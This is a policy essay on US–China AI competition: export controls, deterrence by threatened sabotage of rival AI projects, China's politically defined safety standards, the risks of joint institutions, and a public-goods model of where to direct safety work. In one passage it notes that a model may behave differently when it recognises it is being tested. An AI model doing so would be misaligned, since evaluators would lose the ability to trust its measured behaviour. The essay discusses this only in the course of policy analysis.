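The best-known argument that a lead makes caution possible comes from Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to begin doing AI research, which would speed up progress and make the systems harder to control. At that point a country might need to pause for six months, or move much of its computing power to safety research. A country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead to do this, but one only two months ahead would feel it had to keep going.

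Anthropic makes the same argument about companies and governments today. If Chinese laboratories are close behind, American ones will feel more pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate.

At least one company has used a lead in this way. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, only to selected partners so that they could repair their software first. With the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. The head start would have helped much less if a Chinese company had published the weights of an equally capable model the same week.

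An American lead might also make an agreement easier to reach. McGuire thinks that if Beijing saw a wide and growing gap, and regarded American AI as a serious threat, it would accept limits on itself in return for even modest limits on the United States. He also thinks it would be more likely to comply, because it would expect better American models to catch any cheating. Aschenbrenner proposed waiting until the United States was clearly going to win, then offering China a deal modeled on the nuclear non-proliferation regime, with a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference.

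Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a simpler version of the argument at the May summit. He told CNBC (2026) that the two countries could have "fulsome discussions" about AI "because we are in the lead", and doubted that China would be having the same discussions if it were that far ahead. But McGuire himself says that Beijing had long wanted an AI dialogue, so its willingness to talk is poor evidence of American leverage. Better evidence would be China accepting a limit it would otherwise have refused.

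Nuclear history doesn't clearly support the leverage argument. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it offered to put the technology under international control. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. It did sign the 1963 test ban while it was well behind, but the first agreement to cap the two countries' missiles came in 1972, after it had largely caught up. China's record supports the argument even less. The United States has several times as many warheads, yet China has refused to negotiate limits and says the countries with the largest arsenals should cut first.

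McGuire could reply that AI differs from nuclear weapons because a country that is behind in AI can't count on a small arsenal to deter attack. That is reasonable if AI soon brings a decisive military advantage. If progress is slower, China can decline to bargain until it is stronger, as it did with nuclear weapons.

Using a lead to make time for safety work also reduces the pressure it puts on Beijing to make a deal. Suppose the United States is 18 months ahead and spends 12 of them on safety work. If Chinese companies keep moving at the same speed, the lead falls to six months. It would shrink less if Chinese companies depend on following the leader, as ChinaTalk argues.

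A very large American lead would also create a problem of trust, because China would keep its promises for fear of American reprisal but would have little way to make the United States keep its own. Chinese contacts told Graylin that they were willing to cooperate but doubted the United States would honour an agreement. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* objects to McGuire's goal itself and questions whether talks should aim to constrain AI development at all.

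### The danger of too large a lead

Supporters of export controls disagree about how far ahead the United States should try to get. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also favour restricting chips, to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states, which they think is in both China's and the United States' interest. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. But they warn against trying for a monopoly on superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks), because they expect China would sabotage the attempt.

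*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the threat of sabotage would keep the peace, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation did, and calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction. If one country seemed about to gain permanent dominance, the other could hack its AI project or attack its data centres. Each country would know this and hold back from seeking dominance.

McGuire wants Beijing to see a wide, growing gap and a serious threat to its security. Those are close to the conditions under which Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage. Aschenbrenner saw the danger too, and he intended his deal partly to head off a last-ditch Chinese attack. The offer would be hard to time, because it would have little leverage if it came too early and China might attack before a later one.

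Deterrence has its own weaknesses. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would find it hard to tell how close a rival was, so they might strike too early or too late. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if companies learned to protect their projects from hacking, only missiles could make the threat of sabotage credible. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics that states are likely to threaten sabotage anyway, so it makes sense to add measures that make the situation more stable.

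Events since 2024 have made this more urgent without settling it. Neither country has pulled far ahead, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026), companies led by Anthropic and OpenAI have begun using their best models to train the next ones. Many in the industry think the first company to master this could leave everyone else behind. Aschenbrenner had expected China to respond to such progress with a huge state effort to build more computing power than the United States. Instead, China has stayed close with far fewer chips, partly through renting and distillation.

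### Whether pressure discredits safety

Chinese state media already describe American safety proposals as a cover for holding China back. In a September essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a slowdown together with chip controls. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reported that the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit", according to the Trivium China Podcast. An account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV has warned that safety talks themselves could become another attempt at containment, according to a column in Jewish World Review.

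Anthropic has a commercial interest here. It competes with Chinese companies that charge much less, and its *2028* paper asks the US government to restrict their access to chips, act against their copying of American models and promote American AI abroad. All three would help Anthropic's sales. That makes the company a poor messenger in Beijing, but it doesn't make its safety argument wrong, since Aschenbrenner and McGuire reach much the same conclusion and don't sell models.

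Supporters of pressure can reply that China has kept talking. Beijing agreed to a new AI dialogue in May and to a channel for reporting serious incidents in September, while the main chip controls stayed in place. China also has its own reasons to fear AI. Its spy chief publicly warned about AI threatening Communist Party control, and an American official quoted by the Los Angeles Times believed the warning reflected private opinion in Xi's government. If Chinese officials are already afraid of AI, their resentment of chip controls may not stop them from cooperating against terrorists.

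Pressure may limit what governments agree to, though. They may one day want to check compliance with an AI agreement through features built into chips. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that tighter chip controls would make China less willing to accept such checks and would push it toward chips that no American company designs. He concedes that the controls might still be worthwhile.

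### Chips for safety testing

Several people at Chinese AI companies told Graylin that American restrictions make their models less safe, because a lab short of computing power will use less of it for testing. They argued that if the United States really cared about safety, it would let them have more chips.

The chip shortage can't explain most of the gap in safety practice. Anthropic notes that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These tests need far less computing power than training a model, and publishing the results needs almost none. Graylin found that the laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, so they would probably use extra chips to build better models. A Chinese regulation requiring the tests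 would therefore improve safety practice more than supplying more chips would.

### Whether the lead would go to caution

The most serious doubt about this view is whether the United States would use a longer lead to work on safety. In June 2026 Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September President Trump called efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. He also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

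McGuire and Anthropic could answer that this is how a government behaves when its lead is only a few months, and that an 18-month lead would weaken the argument against slowing down. But none of the people Qian met in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. American companies also race each other, so a two-year lead over China would not give OpenAI more time if Anthropic were two weeks behind.

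The Trump administration has taken some precautions, including a loose framework, introduced over the summer, for releasing the most advanced American models. According to the Los Angeles Times, the models themselves had alarmed officials. If so, fear of the technology did more to prompt caution than distance from China did.

Ding also doubts that a large American lead produces safer outcomes, and cites a theoretical paper by Armstrong and colleagues, who found that adding competitors to a race sometimes reduces the danger. But that result concerns the number of competitors, so it is only weak evidence about the effect of a larger lead. A longer lead would probably make caution easier, but a government would still have to require it.

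### What research share means on this view

People who favour pressure see China's share of AI papers and talent as a measure of a rival's strength. Anthropic describes Chinese researchers as world-class and says that a lack of computing power holds them back. The better the researchers are, the more China would gain from each extra chip, so a high research share strengthens the case for controls.

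This camp cares less about how many papers China publishes than about chips and how many months China lags behind the United States. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that China published more AI papers than the United States but did not seem to have produced any of the recent key breakthroughs. McGuire's argument doesn't use publication figures. On this view, a large research community doesn't make outreach more likely to work, and if China's strength in research helps it catch up, American leverage falls and an agreement becomes harder to reach.

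Most of the advice is for the American government, since a charity or a university can't tighten export controls. McGuire concedes that official talks could build relationships that later negotiators might use, and Anthropic supports discussions with Chinese AI experts even before the United States has a longer lead. Neither suggests which researchers or institutions to approach.

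## The case against building safety institutions with China

McGuire and Anthropic expect an agreement with China to be worth more once the United States is further ahead. Other critics raise problems with Chinese institutions themselves that a longer American lead wouldn't solve. Most haven't written specifically about joint safety institutes, and few oppose all contact, but their evidence matters for any plan to share a testing centre, write a common standard or sign a partnership with a body such as CnAISDA.

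### Political control as safety

Chinese policy treats control of political speech as the top priority in AI safety, according to Alex Colville of the China Media Project. If so, a foreign institute that worked with a Chinese one on safety could lend its reputation to censorship.

The best evidence for this case is the national standard behind China's filing system for chatbots, which took effect in November 2025. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation of the final text, lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting subversion, harming the national image and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to individuals, such as breaches of privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in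 sensitive services such as medicine. The list does not include loss of human control or help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, although a catch-all for content that other laws prohibit might cover some of this.

The categories apply at every stage of building a model. Before collecting training data from a website, a company must check a sample, and it can't use the site if more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means content from the first four groups. At least 90% of the finished model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. An appendix on testing calls for 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by training its model to avoid politics altogether. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts while companies compete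 so hard and release models so quickly.

A key body in the drafting also helped write sample test questions that show how broad the political categories are. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible "terrorism and extremism". Senior officials have similar priorities. In September 2026 China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, warned of software flaws and malware, but his chief concern was "hostile forces" using AI to wage "public-opinion wars", according to The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*.

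*PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, by Yaqiu Wang (2026) for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, argues that these controls carry over to products built on Chinese models. A chatbot in Uganda built on Alibaba's Qwen-3 repeats Beijing's preferred account of China and softens criticism of Uganda's government. Wang also finds that China's proposals for global AI governance stress state sovereignty and make no commitment to free expression or access to information.

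Shared institutions might lend legitimacy to China's approach to AI, as the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) shows. Twenty-nine countries founded WAICO, which is based in Shanghai, in July 2026. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) calls it a push to shape global governance outside the United Nations system, and lists Brazil and Indonesia among the founders as well as Russia and Venezuela. But the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the launch. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi proposed in 2023. The founding agreement promises AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". A country that joined to get a say on catastrophic risks would also lend its name to anything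 else the organisation later called safe.

Supporters of cooperation can reply that the dangers both governments fear can be separated from content control. A test of whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent doesn't depend on anyone's view of Taiwan. Chinese researchers already draw this distinction. Their SALAD-Bench, as Singer and colleagues note, is a set of safety tests that covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Even Colville thinks scientists and policymakers are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks.

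Keeping politics out of a safety agreement requires narrow wording. An agreement against AI-assisted "terrorism" would fail, since the Chinese sample questions use that word to cover art. An agreement to test whether models give working instructions for a listed chemical agent would leave much less room for politics. Politics is also easier to keep out of one test than out of an institution, because an institution will take on new work over the years and its members will have to agree each time on what counts as safety. But refusing to build an institution would do nothing about the Ugandan chatbot, because political controls spread through the cheap models people download.

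### Who controls the partner

Critics also object that no Chinese partner is independent of the state. By law, the president of a public university works under the leadership of its Communist Party committee. Singer and colleagues add that university presidents are generally Party officials, so research priorities stay in line with national goals. Private companies have to let Party members organise, and Party rules call for a branch wherever there are at least three members. Founders who need official approval for every public chatbot have good reason to keep officials happy, even if the branch does not run the company. Charities have no more freedom, because Article 4 of the 2016 Charity Law puts their work under the Party's leadership, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*.

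Military–civil fusion adds the risk that civilian research will reach the army or the police. *CCP on the Quad*, a 2024 report by the Republican majority staff of a US House committee, made this case against American universities. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) describes two laboratories that have written about 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020. One, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, has a director from CETC, the state company that built the policing platform behind mass detention in Xinjiang. The other, Zhejiang Lab, works with six institutes of the Chinese military. Carnegie Mellon researchers worked with Zhejiang Lab on software that tracks several people through a crowd, which has obvious uses for the police. Other examples are weaker. The worry about a Stanford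 medical imaging project is that its techniques could be extended to surveillance, which is true of much computer vision.

CnAISDA's members include the China Center for Information Industry Development, an industry ministry body that has little connection to AI safety but offers testing services to the military industry. Singer and colleagues call it the most surprising participant and suggest it may be there to provide administrative support or to speak for industrial development.

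The 2017 National Intelligence Law affects every Chinese partner, whatever its history. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they know of it. A Chinese professor could therefore be asked for a foreign colleague's data and be unable to disclose the request. Lawyers disagree about how far the duty extends, and in 2019 Premier Li Keqiang said that China would not ask its companies to spy on other countries. But a foreign partner cannot check whether such requests are made, and has no independent Chinese court to complain to.

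Chinese institutions answer to their government, which matters little for research that both sides intend to publish. It matters more for unpublished work, such as a list of prompts that get a model to help with a weapon, because the government could obtain it. It matters most for a joint testing institute, which is useful only if people believe its verdicts. Outsiders would doubt that a Chinese institute could publish a finding that embarrassed a national champion or a ministry. American testers answer to a government too, but Congress, the courts and the press can challenge them.

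Defenders of joint work answer that Chinese institutions vary widely and that careful screening can tell them apart. None of the projects that the Human Rights Foundation describes is safety research, and the Shanghai institute it describes is not Shanghai AI Lab, the CnAISDA member with a similar name. Kharon, a company that sells data on sanctions and security risks, has written about a hypersonics project at a centre of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The same university also published a 2024 working report, led by Xue Lan of Tsinghua, that called AI safety a global public good. A ban on the whole university would stop contact with both groups.

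Researchers ordinarily screen a potential partner by checking sanctions lists, military links and whether export rules cover the subject. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that these checks cover little that is specific to AI. They also ask whether the work would make models more dangerous, reveal sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software. They conclude that two areas may be particularly suitable for cooperation: methods for verifying that the other side is keeping an agreement, and shared protocols. Their analysis deliberately leaves out the benefits of the work, so it can show which projects are less risky but not which are worth the effort.

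Better verification would also make a partner's independence less important. Dong Ting, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, notes that Cold War arms control relied on seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections because neither side trusted the other. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong proposes tamper-evident records of what a model did and tests that outsiders can repeat. Dong admits that these tools are at an early stage and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

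Screening has practical limits. The United States has issued a good deal of guidance on research security but few firm rules, so universities do the checking themselves, often without the resources or the will, according to experts cited by Kharon. In Europe, the volume of joint research makes screening difficult. *AI entanglements*, a report by the Berlin-based China think tank MERICS, counted nearly 37,000 joint European–Chinese papers on AI between 2017 and 2022. Safety research is a small enough field to screen project by project, but even a thorough check covers only what a partner has done so far, and the Chinese state can make new demands later.

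### Whether outreach backfires

The third worry is that foreign enthusiasm could turn China against safety work. *AI Safety in China: Part 2* (2023), a LessWrong forum post by a writer with family and business ties in China, guessed that only 10 to 20 people there had jobs in the field. Most were expatriates from effective altruism, a movement that uses careful reasoning to try to do as much good as possible. The writer thought their outreach had failed, partly because many Chinese people distrust anyone who advertises their altruism. As an analogy, the writer imagined China proposing AI disarmament to the United States in 2001, when Washington would have suspected manipulation, madness or both. The writer recommended paying Chinese researchers well for technical safety work and letting their standing shift opinion, since Beijing listens to Chinese experts.

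The Chinese government now seems less likely to ignore foreign money for safety institutions than the writer expected. China's 2016 Overseas NGO Law requires foreign non-profits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the oversight of the public security authorities. In the years after the law, many Chinese non-profits went from raising 80–90% of their money abroad to raising 80–90% at home. ChinaTalk doubts that Beijing would allow large foreign grants even if it fully accepted the case for acting on AI risk. A sudden flow of money could also look like a foreign influence operation and get the Chinese recipients in trouble.

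Resentment has since grown among the people outreach most needs to reach. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The post went viral, and most comments supported it. Zhang (2026) concludes in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* that the Chinese people in closest contact with the American AI community are starting to see it as driven by "anti-Chinese ideology". A viral post and its comments are a poor sample of Chinese researchers, but Dong makes a similar complaint more calmly, writing that phrases such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have come to protect American companies and make export controls look respectable.

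Liu does not dismiss the dangers of AI, and in the same post mourns a "cruel arms race" that Liu feels unable to leave. The anger is about American companies controlling the technology, and Anthropic has fed it by repeatedly asking for safety rules and chip controls together. The backfire argument therefore counts against McGuire's approach at least as much as against fellowships and workshops. Charities will also find it harder to keep their distance from Anthropic. ChinaTalk expects Western giving for AI safety, now perhaps $250–600 million a year, to pass $1 billion next year as Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Chinese officials could then trace a safety grant to shareholders of the company that their state media attack most.

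Chinese organisations already lead much of the safety work, which weakens the view that China's concern with AI safety was imported from abroad. In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI briefed staff at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco (Maxwell, 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*). Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that people would be "eliminated" if they did nothing about advanced AI. In September 2026 Xiao Qian argued for practical safety cooperation alongside competition.

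CnAISDA's history suggests that foreign influence and domestic initiative can work together. Singer and colleagues trace the association to Chinese scientists who were already worried in the late 2010s. After the British and American governments announced safety institutes at the Bletchley summit, Chinese experts began to want a counterpart. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, comments by the American physicist Max Tegmark prompted several Chinese panellists to speak in favour of the idea. Chinese experts and officials then argued among themselves for months over its form, and chose one that suited their politics. This fits Kendra Schaefer's view, given on the Trivium China Podcast, that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

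American scientists who appear with Chinese colleagues may also lose influence in Washington, even if they gain some in Beijing. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held an event on AI's existential threat. Its four panellists included Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who directs a Beijing safety institute. A Bitcoin Policy Institute report listed the event as evidence of foreign influence on American AI policy, according to Fox News' *Chinese propaganda, Singham network, foreign dark money linked to campaigns*.

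### What each argument rules out

The arguments count against different forms of engagement:

| | Joint institutions | Joint research | Foreign funding | Talks and visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safety" includes political control | Ruled out unless the founding text names specific dangers | Open on narrow topics | Open on narrow topics | Open |
| Partners lack independence | Ruled out if others must trust their verdicts | Open after screening, for publishable work | Ruled out for bodies with military or police ties | Open, if visitors assume the state will hear |
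| Outreach can backfire | Open if Chinese bodies want them | Open if Chinese researchers help set the agenda | Ruled out on a large scale | Open by invitation, but not as a campaign |

The case against is strongest for a joint institute with a broad safety mandate, because it would need a shared definition of safety and verdicts that people outside China believed. Two separate institutes could avoid most of these problems by each running the same narrow tests and publishing the results. Bucknall and colleagues call this coordination, in which each side pursues a common goal independently, as opposed to collaboration, in which they work on it together. The institutes would lose whatever their staff could learn by working side by side, but neither would have to vouch for the other.

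## Whether share is the right guide to where safety work goes

Supporters of outreach to China and supporters of export controls both tend to cite its weight in AI as a reason for their policy. Another view is that a country's share of AI is the wrong place to start, because it doesn't show how much the world would gain from a little more safety effort there. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) come close to this view in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, where they argue that the remedy should match the problem. It wastes time to negotiate a treaty for a safety measure that single companies can put in place, or to concentrate on single companies when the measure needs several countries.

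Smallpox shows how a country's share of research can be a poor guide to where money should go. By the late 1960s rich countries had eliminated the disease at home, and it survived in poor countries that did little medical research. A funder who followed countries' shares of medical research would have spent the money in the United States and Europe, where the disease was already gone. The economist Scott Barrett reports in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that foreign donors instead put about $98 million into the eradication programme, and that the United States alone then gained about $150 million a year, mainly because it could stop vaccinating.

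### Three ways to add up effort

Economists have a simple way to describe such cases. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that people's separate contributions to a public good can combine in different ways:

- **Sum.** Every contribution counts, as with cuts in greenhouse gases, where it doesn't matter which country makes them.
- **Minimum, or weakest link.** Everyone gets only as much protection as the smallest contributor provides, as with a chain or the eradication of a disease.
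- **Maximum, or best shot.** Only the largest contribution counts. American researchers developed the polio vaccines, for example, and the whole world uses them.

Barrett's 2007 book *Why cooperate?* applies the same division to problems between countries. Anomaly (2009), reviewing the book, describes the division as a spectrum, from goods that need every country's contribution to goods that need only one country's.

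Hirshleifer also worked out that voluntary effort falls least short under the minimum, because a country that slacks off lowers its own protection and can't count on others to make up the difference. It falls furthest short under the maximum, because every country can wait for another to do the work. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this in the laboratory and found the least free-riding under the minimum and the most under the maximum.

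A country that is the weakest link has some reason of its own to improve. If Chinese officials fear an engineered pandemic as much as anyone, they may tighten their rules without foreign help. Outreach would then do the most good where they underestimate the danger or don't know how to reduce it.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that safety effort, the care that a typical AI project takes, is 3 in China and 8 elsewhere. One unit of outreach, say a year of one person's work, raises it by 0.5 in China or 0.2 elsewhere. The effect is larger in China because the first improvements are usually the easiest. China's share of the world's AI activity is *s*.

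Under the sum, effort in each place counts in proportion to the activity there, so the world's total is 3*s* + 8(1 − *s*). A unit of outreach adds 0.5*s* if it goes to China and 0.2(1 − *s*) if it goes elsewhere. China is the better choice if 0.5*s* is greater than 0.2(1 − *s*), which is true when *s* is above 0.286.

Under the minimum, the world's level of safety is 3, the lower of the two figures. A unit in China raises it to 3.5, and a unit elsewhere changes nothing. Under the maximum, the level is 8, so a unit elsewhere raises it to 8.2 and a unit in China changes nothing.

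| How effort adds up | Gain from a unit in China | Gain from a unit elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, China's share 17.8% | 0.089 | 0.164 |
| Sum, China's share 29.2% | 0.146 | 0.142 |
| Minimum, any share | 0.5 | 0 |
| Maximum, any share | 0 | 0.2 |

The two shares are Stanford's published figure for China's AI papers in 2024 and the same figure recalculated without papers whose country is missing from the publication database. Under the sum, excluding those papers is enough to reverse the answer, while under the minimum and the maximum, China's share has no effect on it.

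Hirshleifer's version of the sum has no weights, so a unit of effort in China would always add more (0.5 compared with 0.2). Share matters here only because the weights make effort count for more where there is more activity.

Outreach to China is better under the sum if it is at least (1 − *s*)/*s* times as effective as outreach elsewhere. That is 4.6 times if China's share is 17.8% and 2.4 times if it is 29.2%. Those shares are based on papers, and other measures of activity give different thresholds. Counting only the United States and China, the threshold is 1.7 times based on notable models, of which the United States has 59 and China 35, and 16 times based on computing power, of which the United States has 16 times as much. The choice of indicator therefore matters much more than how papers are counted. Nobody knows the true ratio of effectiveness to within a factor of several, so a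 more exact share would rarely settle whether outreach to China is better.

### Which AI risks fit which case

Different AI problems belong in different rows of that table. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 review from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, points out that some depend on a single actor and others on a combination of actors.

Engineered pandemics are the clearest case for directing safety work to where safeguards are weakest, rather than where share is largest. Barrett classes defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good, since a pathogen released in one country threatens all the others. Someone who wants a model's help to make such a pathogen needs only one capable model with poor safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls the risk from open-weight models inherently global because they spread so easily. Even harmless extra training can weaken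 their safeguards, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*.

The weakest link need not be Chinese, however. In August 2025 OpenAI tested its own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, on the practical laboratory knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed OpenAI model. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, did about as well. The best models scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

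Suppose, in the invented example, that an American open-weight developer is at 3.2. A unit of outreach in China would then raise the minimum only from 3 to 3.2, and a second unit there would add nothing until someone also reached the American developer. Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models, so the next dangerous ability to become downloadable will probably come from one of them. China is therefore the likelier weak link today, but a single American release could change that.

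Others doubt that open-weight models are the weakest link. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk they add beyond closed models, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may make them less safe. Better defences would also make the weakest link matter less. If one country developed a way to make a vaccine within days of any outbreak, and shared it, protection from pandemics would depend more on the maximum effort by any country than on the minimum.

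General safety research comes closest to a sum, because a new test, a failed replication or a collection of attacks on models adds something wherever the work is done. A country's share of AI research is therefore a reasonable guide here, though its share of all AI papers only roughly indicates its share of the people who could do safety research.

Blomquist and colleagues would put part of this research under the maximum. They suggest that formal verification, or proving mathematically that a system behaves as intended, may depend on a breakthrough that everyone could then use. A funder who agreed would look for the strongest group, which might be in Beijing, however many other groups worked nearby. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, treats the minimum and maximum as extreme cases, with "weaker-link" goods between the minimum and the sum, and "better-shot" goods between the sum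 and the maximum. Safety research is probably a better-shot good, since small results accumulate but a few matter far more than the rest.

On some views, the first AI system able to automate AI research will matter more than any of this, because its developer could pull far ahead of everyone else. The maximum fits this case only roughly, because the outcome depends on how careful that developer is. If it is careless, a more careful rival can't make up for it.

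If *p* is the chance that a Chinese company is first, outreach to China adds 0.5*p* on average and outreach elsewhere adds 0.2(1 − *p*), so China is the better choice only if *p* is above 28.6%. The threshold is the same as under the sum, but it applies to the chance of being first instead of to share. Chinese companies are about six months behind and have much less computing power, so *p* is probably below 28.6%. A theft of model weights or a long American pause could raise *p*.

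In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the hope that a careful leader could build superhuman AI safely. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the book's website, argues that even a joint international project would need a ban everywhere else, because its members would otherwise run out of time. Its deeper objection is that nobody knows how to build such a system safely. If so, any project that went ahead could cause the catastrophe, and a ban would fail if it left out either China or the United States.

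### Matching indicators to targets

Where share does matter, it has to be a share of something that the work can affect. Different indicators suit different kinds of engagement:

| Indicator | China's position | Work it can guide | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | About 30% of the world's AI papers | Academic exchange and joint research | How many authors could work on severe risks |
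| Talent | 41% of authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference | Fellowships and training | Where people will work afterwards |
| Models and computing power | 35 notable models to 59 American ones, with far less computing power | Company commitments and shared testing | Whether executives will listen to outsiders |
| State power | Companies must file models with a regulator before launch | Diplomacy and technical standards | Which dangers officials want to control |

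People go wrong when they use China's share in one row to draw conclusions about another. China's 30% share of papers is a fair reason to expect that a Chinese university will have good partners for research that Bucknall and colleagues consider suitable for cooperation between rivals, such as ways to verify an agreement. But we can't infer from it that Moonshot will delay a release.

The number of people safety work needs to reach also has little to do with China's share. About seven companies make most of China's strongest models, and a commitment from one of them would cover every downloaded copy of its next model. A rule from the Chinese government could bind all seven. The value of talking to officials therefore depends on their power over companies, and would be much the same if China published half as many papers.

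### What else the effort could achieve

Even if outreach to China does some good, the same money or time might do more elsewhere. The obvious alternative is working with American companies, which have the most capable models and will probably be the first to automate AI research. Someone who thinks the first system that can do this research matters most should usually work with them.

Safety work is scarce nearly everywhere, which weakens the usual reply that work with China is neglected. 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few hundred people in the world work full-time on technical AI safety, so one more person in San Francisco may still add a lot. China's advantage in neglectedness is therefore smaller than it looks from a head count of China specialists.

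Safety progress in the United States can also disappear. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that a 2023 executive order required companies building powerful AI to share safety details with the government, and that the requirement ended after a change of administration. Measures that companies build into their own testing may last longer, in any country.

The comparison also depends on who does the work. 80,000 Hours thinks that people without strong Chinese language skills and some familiarity with the culture will struggle to get far in jobs based in China. If such a person could raise effort in China by only 0.05 instead of the example's 0.5, China's share would have to be above 80% for the work to be worthwhile by that calculation. For a Chinese researcher with friends at DeepSeek, the required share might be very low.

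Some career choices are hard to reverse. 80,000 Hours warns that a long stay in China, or close continuing contact with people there, could make it harder to get an American security clearance. Some of the Chinese companies it lists as possible employers, including Huawei and Z.ai, are under American trade restrictions. Taking such a job could therefore make it harder to work on AI policy in Washington later.

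Singapore is another alternative, and its tiny share of AI makes it a good test of the case for following share. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of an international meeting of scientists. It argues that rivals can share some safety advances because these bring little competitive advantage, and gives the example of Boeing and Airbus, which cooperate on aviation safety. Blomquist and colleagues also see a role for countries that have advanced AI but aren't part of a rivalry, though they note that the strongest AI countries are all competing with one another.

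If a unit spent on such meetings raised effort by 0.1 in both China and the rest of the world, it would add 0.1 under the sum, the minimum and the maximum, whatever their shares. That is less than the best choice in each row of the first table, but it is never zero. A funder who doesn't know which case applies might reasonably put some money into these meetings, provided that people with influence over Chinese and American companies attend.

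### Limits of the model

The largest weakness of this calculation is that the effects of outreach, 0.5 and 0.2, are guesses, and past contact provides only rough evidence about them. The effects could also be negative. 80,000 Hours warns that one person acting alone and mistakenly can set back a whole field. If a clumsy campaign lowered effort in China by 0.5, the world would lose 0.146 under the sum, with China's share at 29.2%, but the full 0.5 under the minimum. People who believe China is the weakest link therefore have the most reason to be careful there.

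The model also leaves out how each place reacts to the other. Barrett notes that when the total supply of a good is the sum of what each country supplies, an increase by one country often leads others to supply less. If better safety practice in China led companies elsewhere to reduce their effort by 0.05, the gain from a unit in China would drop from 0.146 to 0.111, less than the 0.142 from a unit elsewhere. But effort elsewhere could as easily rise, for example if Chinese precautions made it harder for American companies to blame China for their own haste. If it rose by 0.05, the gain from a unit in China would be 0.181.

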